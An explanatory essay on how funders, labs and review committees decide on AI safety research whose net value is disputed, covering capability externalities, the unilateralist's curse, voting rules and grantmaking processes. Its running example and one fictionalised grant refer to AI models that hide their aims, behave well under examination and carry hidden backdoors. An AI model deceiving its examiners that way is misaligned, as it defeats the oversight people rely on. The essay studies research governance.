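# How funders and labs review AI safety research whose value is disputed

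## What is contested-sign research, and who reviews it?

*Contested-sign research* is research that some informed people expect to do net good and others expect to do net harm. AI safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, whether through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend, but some of it also makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. As a result, researchers who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic can disagree about whether a given safety project should be done at all.

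A researcher who believes in such a project can often carry it out and post the result online. Funders, AI companies and research institutes have limited this in four ways. Grantmakers screen proposals, and companies review papers before release. Some organisations appoint a coordinator or committee to control who learns of risky work, and at least one institute has kept its results internal by default. Much of the debate is in essays on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites that many safety researchers use, so insiders' opinions are far easier to find than measurements.

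### A method that reads models and makes training cheaper

An invented example shows how the disagreement arises. A small team works on mechanistic interpretability, which *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes as trying to understand the computations behind a neural network's abilities. The team finds a way to tell, during training, what each internal part of a model computes. An auditor could use the method to check whether a model that gives agreeable answers is also working out how to mislead its examiners. But the method also shows which parts of the training computation contribute nothing, and a developer who skips those parts trains the same model for a fifth less money. The team cannot publish the method without also revealing how to save that money, because anyone who uses it can see which computation is unnecessary.

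The example is plausible. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an essay about a new model architecture, judged that the papers behind the architecture would probably not speed up AI development much. Even so, its author came to take the downsides of publishing interpretability work more seriously.

The saving is a *capability externality*, an increase in what AI systems can do that comes as a side effect of safety research, because a developer with a fixed budget can now afford a stronger model. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the example of a researcher who wants a better score on some safety measure. The researcher can build a model that is safer but no more capable in general, or one that is more capable and also scores better on safety. In the second case, the added general ability is the externality. They do not treat it as bad in itself,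 since a more capable model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage. They still advise safety researchers to keep externalities low, because many others already work on capabilities.

Contested-sign research differs from research whose benefit is merely small or uncertain, because it may do harm. If a funder backs a long-shot proof that leads nowhere, it loses money and a few people's time. If it backs the reading method and the pessimists are right, everyone is harmed. Reviewers can err by letting a harmful project through (a *false approval*) or by stopping a beneficial one (a *false refusal*), which can also do harm by leaving the world without a protection it needed. For contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents among its priorities. People may doubt how much incident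 reporting would achieve, but it is hard to see why it would bring a catastrophe closer.

A safety team's effect on capabilities is clearly better measured against its subfield than against the whole AI industry, so a defender of the team can't dismiss that effect just because the group is small. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment* gives rough numbers for both comparisons. It counts some 300,000 AI workers and 300 people working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). But the 2022 meeting of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper amounted to a fiftieth of that subfield. Few of those papers considered very advanced systems, and the paper puts the effective number at about ten, though this is a guess and the count is four years old. *Differential acceleration of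 alignment relevant capabilities* adds that a researcher cannot comfortably claim both that a neglected ability is easy to improve and that the labs have already made all the easy improvements.

### Why informed people disagree about the sign

Whether cheaper training counts as a harm depends on how a person expects AI to go wrong. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a threat model as a systematic assessment of specific mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. In a power-seeking threat model, highly capable AI systems acquire power and use it to kill or disempower humanity. In the polycrisis model that Bales explores, harms such as disinformation and growing inequality aggravate one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* (Shah) divides a threat model into two parts, how developers reach very powerful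 AI and how that AI leads to disaster.

A person's *threat model* is their account of how advanced AI would cause a catastrophe, and it determines which research they think helps. *Threat Model Literature Review* assesses the strengths and weaknesses of each threat model by how useful it is for generating and ranking alignment projects.

Two hypothetical reviewers, Ruth and Tom, are assessing the reading method. Ruth fears that a model will hide its aims and behave well under examination, then act on those aims once people depend on it. Extra years would help her little if nobody could look inside the model at the end of them. The reading method addresses this problem directly.

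Tom fears there will be too little time. Laws, institutions and public understanding change slowly, and as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out, they may not speed up when AI progress does. Technical work also suffers, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), because if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems of any given ability for safety work before stronger ones replace them. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* lists campaigning for a pause and building technology to verify how others use their computing power among the projects that would lose out. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that safety advances almost always shorten the time available, because they raise profits and improve developers' internal tools.

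Tom's position also has a weakness. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how risk depends on the way computing power is divided among capability research, safety research and customers. In that model, slower research lowers the hazard by letting safety knowledge build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it also keeps the world at each level for longer, exposed to whatever danger persists there. A reviewer who thinks the present level is already dangerous may therefore value a delay much less than Tom does.

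Two people can agree on everything about a project and still reach very different conclusions about it. In an example with invented figures, Ruth and Tom both accept that the method makes developers ten percentage points more likely to catch a deceptive model, if one arises, and that cheaper training brings dangerous systems forward by six months.

- Ruth puts the chance of a deceptive model that would cause a catastrophe unless caught at 30 percent. The readings thus remove 0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points of risk. She thinks each lost month adds 0.1 points, or 0.6 over six months. On balance, the method lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2.4 points.
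- Tom puts the chance of such a model at 5 percent, so the readings remove only 0.5 points. He thinks each lost month adds 0.5 points, or 3 over six months. On balance, the method raises the risk by 2.5 points.

Ruth would turn against the method only if it meant losing more than 30 months, and Tom would support it only if it meant losing less than one. If better data on the project showed a loss between one and 30 months, neither would change their mind.

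People also disagree simply because they misjudge the same quantity. This is *noise*. Suppose a third reviewer, Mei, shares Tom's threat model but estimates that cheaper training would bring dangerous systems forward by only two weeks. She counts 0.5 points of benefit against about 0.25 of harm, so she approves. She and Tom disagree about a number that someone could try to estimate properly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves both its safety goal and general abilities. In their example, anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike those a model trained on), safety scores tend to rise with the model's general accuracy, but some methods raise them without improving accuracy much. Reviewers need to choose these tests carefully. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that, across dozens of models, scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capabilities,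 so a higher safety score may reflect little more than an increase in general capability.

*Dual-useness is a ratio* suggests weighing how much a technique improves the odds of success against how much it shortens the time available, rather than sorting techniques into safe and unsafe. This is an improvement, and it would help Mei and Tom. It would not reconcile Ruth and Tom, who already agree on both effects but have no common rate for trading one against the other. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment* makes the general point that net benefit is not an inherent property of a piece of research, because it depends on the research around it and on how one expects the future to go. The real disputes over interpretability and over training models on human feedback involve the same mixture of noise and differing threat models.

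Threat models can still be right or wrong. Either Ruth or Tom is further from the truth about how common deceptive models will turn out to be. But the evidence that would settle this concerns the future of AI in general, and it may arrive too late to guide the decision. People with the same threat model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a committee of five reviewers who all share Ruth's view has much less independent judgement than its size suggests. This is an example of *correlated error*, a mistake that several reviewers make together because they share information, assumptions or incentives.

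### What happens when each researcher decides alone

Noise in people's judgments does damage even when they all want the same thing. Several teams might discover the reading method, and each could publish it without asking anyone. If publication would do harm, most of the teams may see that and stay silent, but one team that overestimates the benefit is enough to release it. This mistake becomes more likely as the number of teams grows. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) gave the name *unilateralist's curse* to the tendency for a harmful action to be taken too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits imported to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and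 destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues observe that people often still disagree about a project's net value after everyone has been thoroughly briefed and has had a chance to deliberate. They also point out that the unilateralist's curse has a reverse form. When any one person can block a project, the person with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good projects fail too often. The same risk arises for anyone who sets up a *gatekeeper*, a person or body whose refusal can stop a project from being funded, started or published.

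When there is no gatekeeper, researchers review their own work, and Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a questionnaire for doing so. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which offers a way of reading and steering a model's internals, answered that it mainly improves transparency and control, because it adjusts a fixed model without making it more capable in general. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), on learning from human feedback, conceded that progress of this kind might lead to capability gains and hasten existential risk. Both papers were published, and their answers may well have been right, but the people who gave those answers had already put months into the work and wanted to see it in print.

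### Funding, starting and sharing

A reviewer can intervene when a team applies for funding, when it is about to start work, or when it has a result to release. At the funding stage, a reviewer of the reading method would see only a proposal and might not know that the method will cut training costs. Deciding whether the work should start also involves guessing, but a refusal at that point prevents the team from producing a dangerous result that could leak. At the release stage, the reviewer knows what the method does, but the team has already learned how to carry it out.

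Biologists have tried review at two of these points, before research starts and before results are shared. Bostrom and colleagues recount how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to halt recombinant DNA research until they could settle whether it was safe. After two studies in the early 2000s raised fears of bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse.

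Opinions differ on which decision matters most. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a collection of researchers' views, Stephen Casper argues that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. Neel Nanda also puts the choice of research ahead of norms about publication. Ruth could reply that a company might audit its own models with the reading method without publishing anything about it, though Tom could add that the company would also keep the saving. Research can also be shared without being fully published, and the same essay recommends that work with high potential to advance capabilities go first to a small number of trusted people and organisations.

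Reviews of whether to share research rely on the idea of an infohazard. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. AI safety researchers commonly use *infohazard* to mean the information itself when spreading it could cause harm, especially by speeding up AI capabilities. Bostrom notes that a general idea, without details, can be enough for a capable developer. For example, a remark over dinner that the readings reveal wasted computation might be enough for a developer to achieve most of the saving. He also notes that clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it.

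The four mechanisms act on these decisions as follows.

| Mechanism | Decision it controls | Who decides | Whom the ruling binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmakers' screening | Funding, and so starting for teams with no other money | The funder's staff or chosen evaluators | Applicants, and only for that funder's money |
| Company publication review | Sharing: whether, when and in what detail | People the company appoints | The company's own researchers |
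| Infohazard coordinator or committee | Sharing, including who inside the organisation may know | The appointed person or group | Members of organisations that accept the arrangement |
| Nondisclosure by default | Sharing: results stay internal unless someone releases them | Whoever has authority to release a result | The organisation's own researchers |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, is the best-known case of nondisclosure by default. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* attributes MIRI's 2018 decision to adopt this policy to concern about short timelines and about advancing capabilities.

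Three of the four mechanisms mainly control sharing, by which point the risky knowledge may already exist. None of the four has much effect outside the organisation that runs it. A funder that rejects the reading method cannot stop the team from applying elsewhere, and a company that suppresses it cannot control what a rival lab does after discovering it a month later.

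## When does a reviewer make better decisions than researchers acting alone?

A reviewer can improve decisions about research whose value is disputed, even without knowing more or having better judgement than the researchers, because giving the decision to one person removes the unilateralist's curse. How much this helps depends on how many teams could act, how accurate the reviewer is, and whether people make their mistakes independently, which they often don't.

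### One reviewer against five free researchers

Bostrom and colleagues model the problem simply. A project has a true value V, which is positive if the project does net good and negative if it does net harm. None of the N actors knows V, so each estimates it with an independent random error that averages zero. All of them want the common good, and each approves the project if its estimate is above zero. The project happens if at least one actor approves it.

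Suppose that publishing the reading method is harmful, with V = −1, and that errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the truth. An actor then approves the project only after overestimating its value by more than 1. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, each actor approves with probability 1 − F(−V), which is 16 percent here. All N actors hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − F(−V)^N. This is about 50 percent with four actors and 58 percent with five.

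If the method is instead beneficial (V = +1), a single reviewer approves it 84 percent of the time, and at least one of five researchers acting alone approves it more than 99.9 percent of the time. Appointing a reviewer cuts approvals of harmful methods from 58 percent to 16 percent, but raises refusals of beneficial ones from almost none to 16 percent. If half of all projects are beneficial and half are harmful, the five researchers get 29 percent of cases wrong and the reviewer gets 16 percent wrong, so the reviewer does better when both mistakes are equally bad.

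The reviewer's advantage disappears when only two teams could act. Two teams acting without review release 29 percent of the harmful projects and withhold 2.5 percent of the good ones, for an average error rate of 16 percent, the same as one judge's. A reviewer of equal skill would therefore make as many mistakes but release fewer harmful projects and withhold more good ones, which would be an improvement only if releasing a harmful project were worse than withholding a good one.

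Reviewers usually know less about a project than the people who did it, but they can still make better decisions. In the model, five teams can each act alone, and letting a harmful project through is as bad as stopping a good one. Under these conditions, a lone reviewer makes fewer mistakes overall than the teams as long as her typical error is less than about 1.8 times theirs. If her error is twice theirs, she does slightly worse than they would on their own. She lets through 31 percent of harmful projects, far fewer than they do, but she also stops 31 percent of good ones.

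The model assumes that researchers judge their own work without bias. If each team instead overrates its method by half a unit, the chance that at least one of five releases the harmful method rises from 58 to 84 percent. A reviewer with no stake in the work has no reason to share this bias, and this may be a better argument for outside review than the unilateralist's curse itself.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a case from physics that resembles the decision about the reading method. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that uranium fission released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, so a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he judged that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project.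 He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but his decision depended on his estimate of that threat.

### How many approvals to require

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' errors. They compared hierarchies, which accept a project only if each level in turn approves it, with polyarchies, which accept a project as soon as any one member approves it. Researchers who can each publish alone form a polyarchy. So do funders who decide separately, but they also face adverse selection, because later funders see disproportionately many projects that earlier ones refused.

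*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also considers committees, in which every member evaluates every project and a set number must approve. Raising that number reduces false approvals and increases false refusals. The figures below are for five independent reviewers, with the same values as before.

| Rule | Harmful project (V = −1) passes | Good project (V = +1) passes |
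|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| Two of five | 18% | 99.7% |
| Three of five (majority) | 3% | 97% |
| Four of five | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five | about 0.01% | 42% |
| Average of the five estimates is above zero | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Requiring unanimity leads to the opposite error from letting each researcher act alone. It almost never lets a harmful project through, but it stops 58 percent of the good ones. Majority voting does much better than either. Averaging the reviewers' estimates of a project's value does better still, because a vote gives a reviewer who finds the project slightly good as much weight as one who finds it disastrous.

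Sah and Stiglitz show that a majority is the best voting rule when reviewers are equally prone to both mistakes and projects are worth zero on average. If the pool of projects is worse, or the harmful ones do more damage, the committee should require more approvals. With the table's figures and equal numbers of good and harmful projects, a majority remains the best rule until a false approval is 5.3 times as bad as a false refusal. From there to about 150 times, the committee should require four of five approvals, and above that, all five.

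A reviewer who fears that one bad release could contribute to a catastrophe may think the ratio is obviously above 150. Tom might say so about the reading method. Ruth would reply that refusing it could also lead to catastrophe, by leaving developers unable to detect a deceptive model. Giving every reviewer a veto is justified only if the harm is far larger than the lost benefit, and that comparison is a large part of what people dispute in contested-sign research.

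A larger committee also needs to require more approvals. If a panel grows from five to ten members but still requires three approvals, the harmful project's chance of passing rises from 3 percent to 20 percent. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals rises with the size of the committee, though by less than the number of members added.

A hierarchy can also save reviewers' time. In a committee of five, every member reads every project. A five-level hierarchy requires the same unanimous approval but stops at the first refusal, so it needs an average of 1.2 readings for a harmful project and 3.6 for a good one. An organisation with few qualified reviewers might therefore prefer a hierarchy, although it would have the same high rate of false refusals as the committee.

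### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a rule for the actors themselves, the *principle of conformity*. When several people are acting for the common good and any of them could act alone, each should become less willing to act, by just enough that the group no longer acts too often. Likewise, someone who could block a project alone should be more reluctant to block it than their own estimate suggests. The paper describes three ways to follow the principle.

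The first is *collective deliberation*, in which the actors share their data and reasoning to try to agree. This is hard when they can't identify one another, and harder when the subject is an infohazard, because telling the others may be the act in dispute. For example, the team with the reading method can't ask every rival laboratory whether publishing would be safe without first giving most of them the saving that the method offers.

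The second is *meta-rationality*, which means adjusting one's own estimate to account for the situation. The idea comes from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, so a sensible bidder bids below their own estimate. A team deciding whether to publish can make the same correction without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the other teams hold back, because otherwise one of them will publish anyway. The others would hold back because their estimates were low, so the team should treat those low estimates as evidence, even though it has never seen them.

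Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be when projects' true values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The rule requires no meetings or gatekeeper. Four actors who follow it release the harmful project about 9 percent of the time instead of 50, and they still release the good one 94 percent of the time.

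To make this correction, each team must know roughly how many others there are, how error-prone they are and whether they are using the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on LessWrong, works through a case in which each person receives a favourable or unfavourable signal about whether to write a paper. Someone with a favourable signal who reasons this way concludes that the paper is probably harmful and doesn't write it. In the comments, the essay's author says that this doesn't rebut Bostrom and colleagues, who already list rationality as a remedy, but that the remedy may be more realistic than they allow. It seems most realistic for a researcher who has read about the curse and can count the rival teams. A researcher who thinks nobody else has had the idea would make no correction.

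The third way is *moral deference*, in which people keep their own opinion of the project but let someone else decide whether to act on it. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Publication review and infohazard coordinators both work like this, since a researcher can believe a refusal was wrong and still obey it.

They imagine a norm under which the tallest person decides, to show how little the authority needs to know. This norm gives the one-judge figures in the table. They don't recommend it, because nothing protects the group from the tallest person's biases and nobody would accept it. Instead, they propose deferring to existing laws and customs where these prevent people from acting alone, holding a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, acting only if one judges that such a vote would pass. Imagining the vote helps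 even if people overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

Choosing who votes is a particular problem in AI safety. Bostrom and colleagues note that people able to carry out a project may be more likely to approve it, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the skills. The people best able to assess the reading method are interpretability researchers, most of whom presumably chose the field because they expected it to help. Adding people who work on other problems would correct for this, but they would know less about the method. There is also the question of whether to give a vote to everyone else who would bear the consequences, a group that vastly outnumbers the researchers.

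### When reviewers make the same mistake

The table assumes that reviewers err independently. If all five make the same error, they vote alike, and every rule passes 16 percent of harmful projects and 84 percent of good ones, just as a single judge would. Fully shared error also removes the unilateralist's curse, because five researchers who share an error and act alone release the harmful project only 16 percent of the time. Review then takes time without changing which projects go ahead.

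Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that J advisers whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.6, five reviewers are worth about one and a half independent ones, and no number of reviewers is worth more than 1.67. At that correlation, a majority of five passes the harmful project 12 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if their errors were independent and 16 percent for one judge. Five researchers acting alone, with the same correlation, release it 38 percent of the time. The panel still does much better than researchers acting alone, but it loses most of its advantage over one judge.

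Experts tend to agree closely. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between two people's forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These figures can't go directly into the formula above, because they describe forecasts rather than errors, and experts who are all correct will also agree. But they suggest that a second or third expert often adds little.

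Broomell and Budescu trace the agreement to people seeing the same data, having similar training and using similar methods. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this, because two people who never speak to each other will still make related mistakes if both rely on the same misleading evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Adding voters then makes a group more reliable only up to a limit, which depends on how often the shared evidence supports the right answer. This limit is low for AI safety reviewers who read the same forums and learned the field from the same people.

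A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by Hornbein (2020), describes an extreme case in which 90 percent of a population take their opinion on some subject from one guru, while the other 10 percent follow many different teachers and all think the guru is wrong. The minority's agreement is better evidence because its members reached it separately, whereas the majority's view amounts to one opinion. A simple count would still favor the guru overwhelmingly.

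Discussion gives reviewers more information, but it also makes their judgements more alike. An organisation can preserve some independence by asking reviewers for written estimates before they talk. It can also choose reviewers whose views are likely to differ. Broomell and Budescu report Hogarth's finding that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation between the group's judgements can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. For a panel of interpretability specialists, the most useful new member may be someone who studies how quickly companies turn research into products.

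A more serious problem arises when reviewers are split between two opposed threat models. Ruth estimated that the reading method would remove 2.4 points of catastrophe risk, and Tom estimated that it would add 2.5. If three reviewers reason like Ruth and two like Tom, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, a majority vote approves the method 98 percent of the time. If two reason like Ruth and three like Tom, the approval rate falls to 2 percent. Having five hundred reviewers in the same proportions would make each result more certain.

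Averaging the estimates only narrows the swing, to 84 percent and 11 percent. An evenly divided panel would average −0.05 and approve or refuse more or less by chance. That may fairly reflect what the panel knows, but it doesn't help a funder. In all of these cases, whoever appoints the panel largely determines the decision by choosing its members.

Sah and Stiglitz's results don't cover this situation because they assume that members have the same objectives and the same chance of recognising a good project, which makes reviewers interchangeable. Ruth and Tom have the same objective, but they aren't interchangeable. One of them may be closer to the truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the total evidence available when a group decides may not settle what is true, in which case even an unlimited number of careful reviewers can be wrong.

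### Does history favour conformity?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience doesn't clearly support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved and whose institutions tried to stop them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access presumably thought that leaking them would do harm, so Ellsberg would have stayed silent if he had followed an imagined vote among them. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) calls it embarrassing that the principle also seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

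"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several explanations for why acting alone seems to have worked well in the past. Successful rebels may be easier to remember than failed ones. The imagined vote on whether Ellsberg should leak the papers could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted him to. People in the past may also have been so deferential that the curse happened to push them closer to the right amount of independent action. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky, and that science and innovation could have been one large gamble, taken by many people over many centuries, that turned out well.

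Whether researchers should now adopt the principle depends on what explains past success. If it was luck, they should adopt it. But if the curse was offsetting a habit of deferring too much, and that habit persists, removing the curse alone could make decisions worse. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that the habit has weakened in science, where people win honours for being original and first. That seems right for academics who build careers by publishing, but less so for employees who would lose their jobs for it.

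Hornbein thinks the pressures against independent action are still strong. He lists loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, the withholding of money and promotion, and above all the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. He argues that in fields that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals who act alone are at most a minor factor. Anyone who wants to stop a project should therefore argue from the specific harm it would do.

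This last demand is reasonable, and a reviewer who refuses the reading method ought to be able to meet it. But contested-sign research doesn't fit Hornbein's description of dangerous fields, because informed people disagree about its dangers and most of those who would publish it mean well. Readers of the essay also argued that new technology increasingly has global effects that nobody can reverse, so a record of mostly reversible mistakes is a poor guide, though another reader answered that people in every age could have said the same. Readers also pointed out that the model assumes everyone is acting for the common good. The Church had its own interests in silencing Galileo, and many officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed.

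The point about the common good weakens the historical objection, because the model then doesn't cover the most famous rebels. It also limits what the model can justify. A researcher has good reason to defer to colleagues who want the same thing and might have seen an error, but the model doesn't justify deferring to a company that would lose money from publication or to a powerful group with its own aims. The 2013 draft made a related point that isn't in the published paper. It described a criminal cartel that any one boss can wreck by walking out, and everyone else is better off if the bosses don't learn to cooperate.

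Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory and asks where it matters in practice. He argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because many later stages exist to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, which he says happens with small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities, and new technologies. He considers that future AI, as distinct from the AI of 2016, fits all three categories.

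His drug example suggests that reviewers at different stages should use different standards. If the team's employer will examine the result before release, a funder considering the reading method is in the malaria researcher's position and can more safely approve a doubtful project. If the team is independent and plans to post its work online, the funder may be the last outsider with any say.

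## How do grantmakers screen disputed projects, and do their refusals hold?

Suppose the team with the reading method is independent, needs $150,000 to develop it, and plans to post the results online. It can approach Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the individual grantmakers who work through Manifund. These funders combine their evaluators' opinions differently, so one can fund a disputed proposal that another rejects, even if the evaluators at both are split in the same way.

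### Staff judgement and averaged scores

Coefficient Giving, which made several grants to MIRI when it was called Open Philanthropy, relies on professional staff. An employee who likes the reading method presumably has to persuade a superior. If so, the organisation would resemble Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies, where a refusal at any level stops a project.

Outsiders can't easily tell how Coefficient's staff treat capability externalities. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and built the process that SFF uses, told Manifund's Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that Coefficient very rarely publishes reasoning that others can check. He also thinks full-time grantmakers suffer from having no direct experience of the work they fund. Habryka is planning a rival funding platform, so he isn't neutral, and Coefficient may weigh these risks carefully in private. But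 if its staff turned down the reading method because it saves developers money, other funders wouldn't know, without asking, that the reason wasn't just a mediocre team.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) mostly funds individuals and small projects. According to its *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, one fund manager acts as principal investigator, assesses a proposal's benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers may then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold. The threshold was 2.9 when the fund described the system, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 earlier.

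Averaging gives an objector a lot of power. If seven managers score the reading method +4 and an eighth scores it −5, the average is 2.875 and the project fails. An enthusiast has much less power because the threshold is close to the top of the scale. If one manager scores the method +5, the project passes when two colleagues score it +2, but fails when three do. Managers don't all have to score every proposal, so there may often be few scores, which makes a single strong objection count for even more. Ruth and Tom's scores of +5 and −5 cancel out, so the project would fail whatever score Mei gave it.

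The same team runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which scores proposals in the same way and expects to set its threshold between 2.5 and 3. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of large downsides. Its managers worry particularly about work that could significantly speed up AI progress and work that companies could use to make dangerous AI look safe. The criteria therefore cover Tom's objection, but they don't set how many lost months would be justified by each deceptive model caught. Each manager has to decide that individually, and the managers say they hold a broad range of views on the dangers.

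Grantmakers don't seem to decide most cases on the basis of possible harm. To show donors what extra money would buy, the Long-Term Future Fund published nine fictionalised proposals based on ones it had narrowly accepted or refused. One would train models with hidden backdoors to study deception, and another would replace parts of a language model with readable programs. The descriptions cover the plan, the applicant's record and the cost, but none mentions how the work could do harm. The fund may have left awkward cases out of a list meant to raise money, but one of its grantmakers has also said that it mostly refuses projects because the expected results don't justify the expense.

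### A process that favours the enthusiast

SFF organises grant recommendations for wealthy funders, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. It uses the *S-process*, short for simulation process. Evaluators called Recommenders state how they would spend the money, the funder decides how much to trust each of them, and software calculates the grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees consideration only to applicants who receive a Speculation Grant, a quick award that any one of a group of trusted individuals can approve. Recommenders can also add applications directly, but they rarely do, and over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. One supporter is therefore enough to get the reading method considered. But the organisers can block these grants, and Habryka told Chen that they had recently done so for advocacy organisations,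 about 25 of which had expected money.

Each Recommender then draws a curve for each application, showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant grows. In one earlier round, which allocated $9.6 million, the software simulated the Recommenders taking turns. On each turn, it allocated $1,000 from one Recommender's share of the money to the application with the highest value on that person's curves at that point. Recommenders could revise their curves as they talked, until the end of the last meeting.

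In an invented example, Ruth and Tom are both Recommenders. Ruth thinks the first dollar given to the reading method does 10 units of good, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $150,000. Her next-best use of money does 4 units of good per dollar, so she funds the method until another dollar would do only 4, which happens at $90,000. Tom thinks every dollar does harm, but he can only withhold his own share of the money. The team gets $90,000, the same amount it would have got if Tom had thought the method useless rather than harmful.

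The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund intends its system to generally favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that all of them want. A Recommender from the $9.6 million round complained that the process hardly distinguished projects that weren't very good from terrible ones, and suggested letting people enter negative values that the others could see.

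In 2025, the enthusiasts' choices often differed from a consensus. Twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks, a main track of six people and two specialised tracks of three each, and together recommended $34.33 million. SFF added a simulated Recommender that averaged all their curves. The announcement lists 88 recommendations, 30 of which were funded entirely by a single track. The averaged Recommender allocated nothing to 57 of the 88, including PIBBSS, a safety research organisation. PIBBSS received just over $1 million, nearly all of it from the three people in the Freedom Track.

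These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. The averaged Recommender had only $3.58 million to direct, so a zero may mean its money ran out, or that others had already given a project most of what it could use. SFF also published the figures by track, so they don't show how often one person acted alone. A more direct sign of disagreement is the asterisk SFF puts beside a recommendation that a Recommender publicly opposes. One project on the 2025 list has a single asterisk. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, has two, which means at least two Recommenders opposed it, but it was still recommended for $667,000.

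In the terms of the previous section, the S-process is a polyarchy. If each of twelve independent judges approves a harmful project 16 percent of the time, at least one of them will approve it 87 percent of the time. The real figure must be much lower, because a project has to seem better than a Recommender's other options, not just better than nothing, and the Recommenders talk to one another. Even so, the process will clearly miss few good projects and fund some that most of the panel would have refused.

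Objectors have some influence through persuasion. In the $9.6 million round, some Recommenders at first wanted to fund several organisations that others thought harmful, and many of those organisations received no money. The group also agreed that scientific and economic progress is generally good, but that hastening artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) is a serious harm. This is one participant's account of one round, but it suggests that concern about advancing AI capabilities can stop a project in the S-process even though no rule gives anyone a veto.

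The funder can also stop a project. Habryka stresses that the funder decides last, after seeing what each Recommender would do with the money, and can give a careless Recommender less or withdraw altogether. This check depends on how closely Tallinn, the funder, examines those plans. He also keeps the right to make grants that the process didn't endorse.

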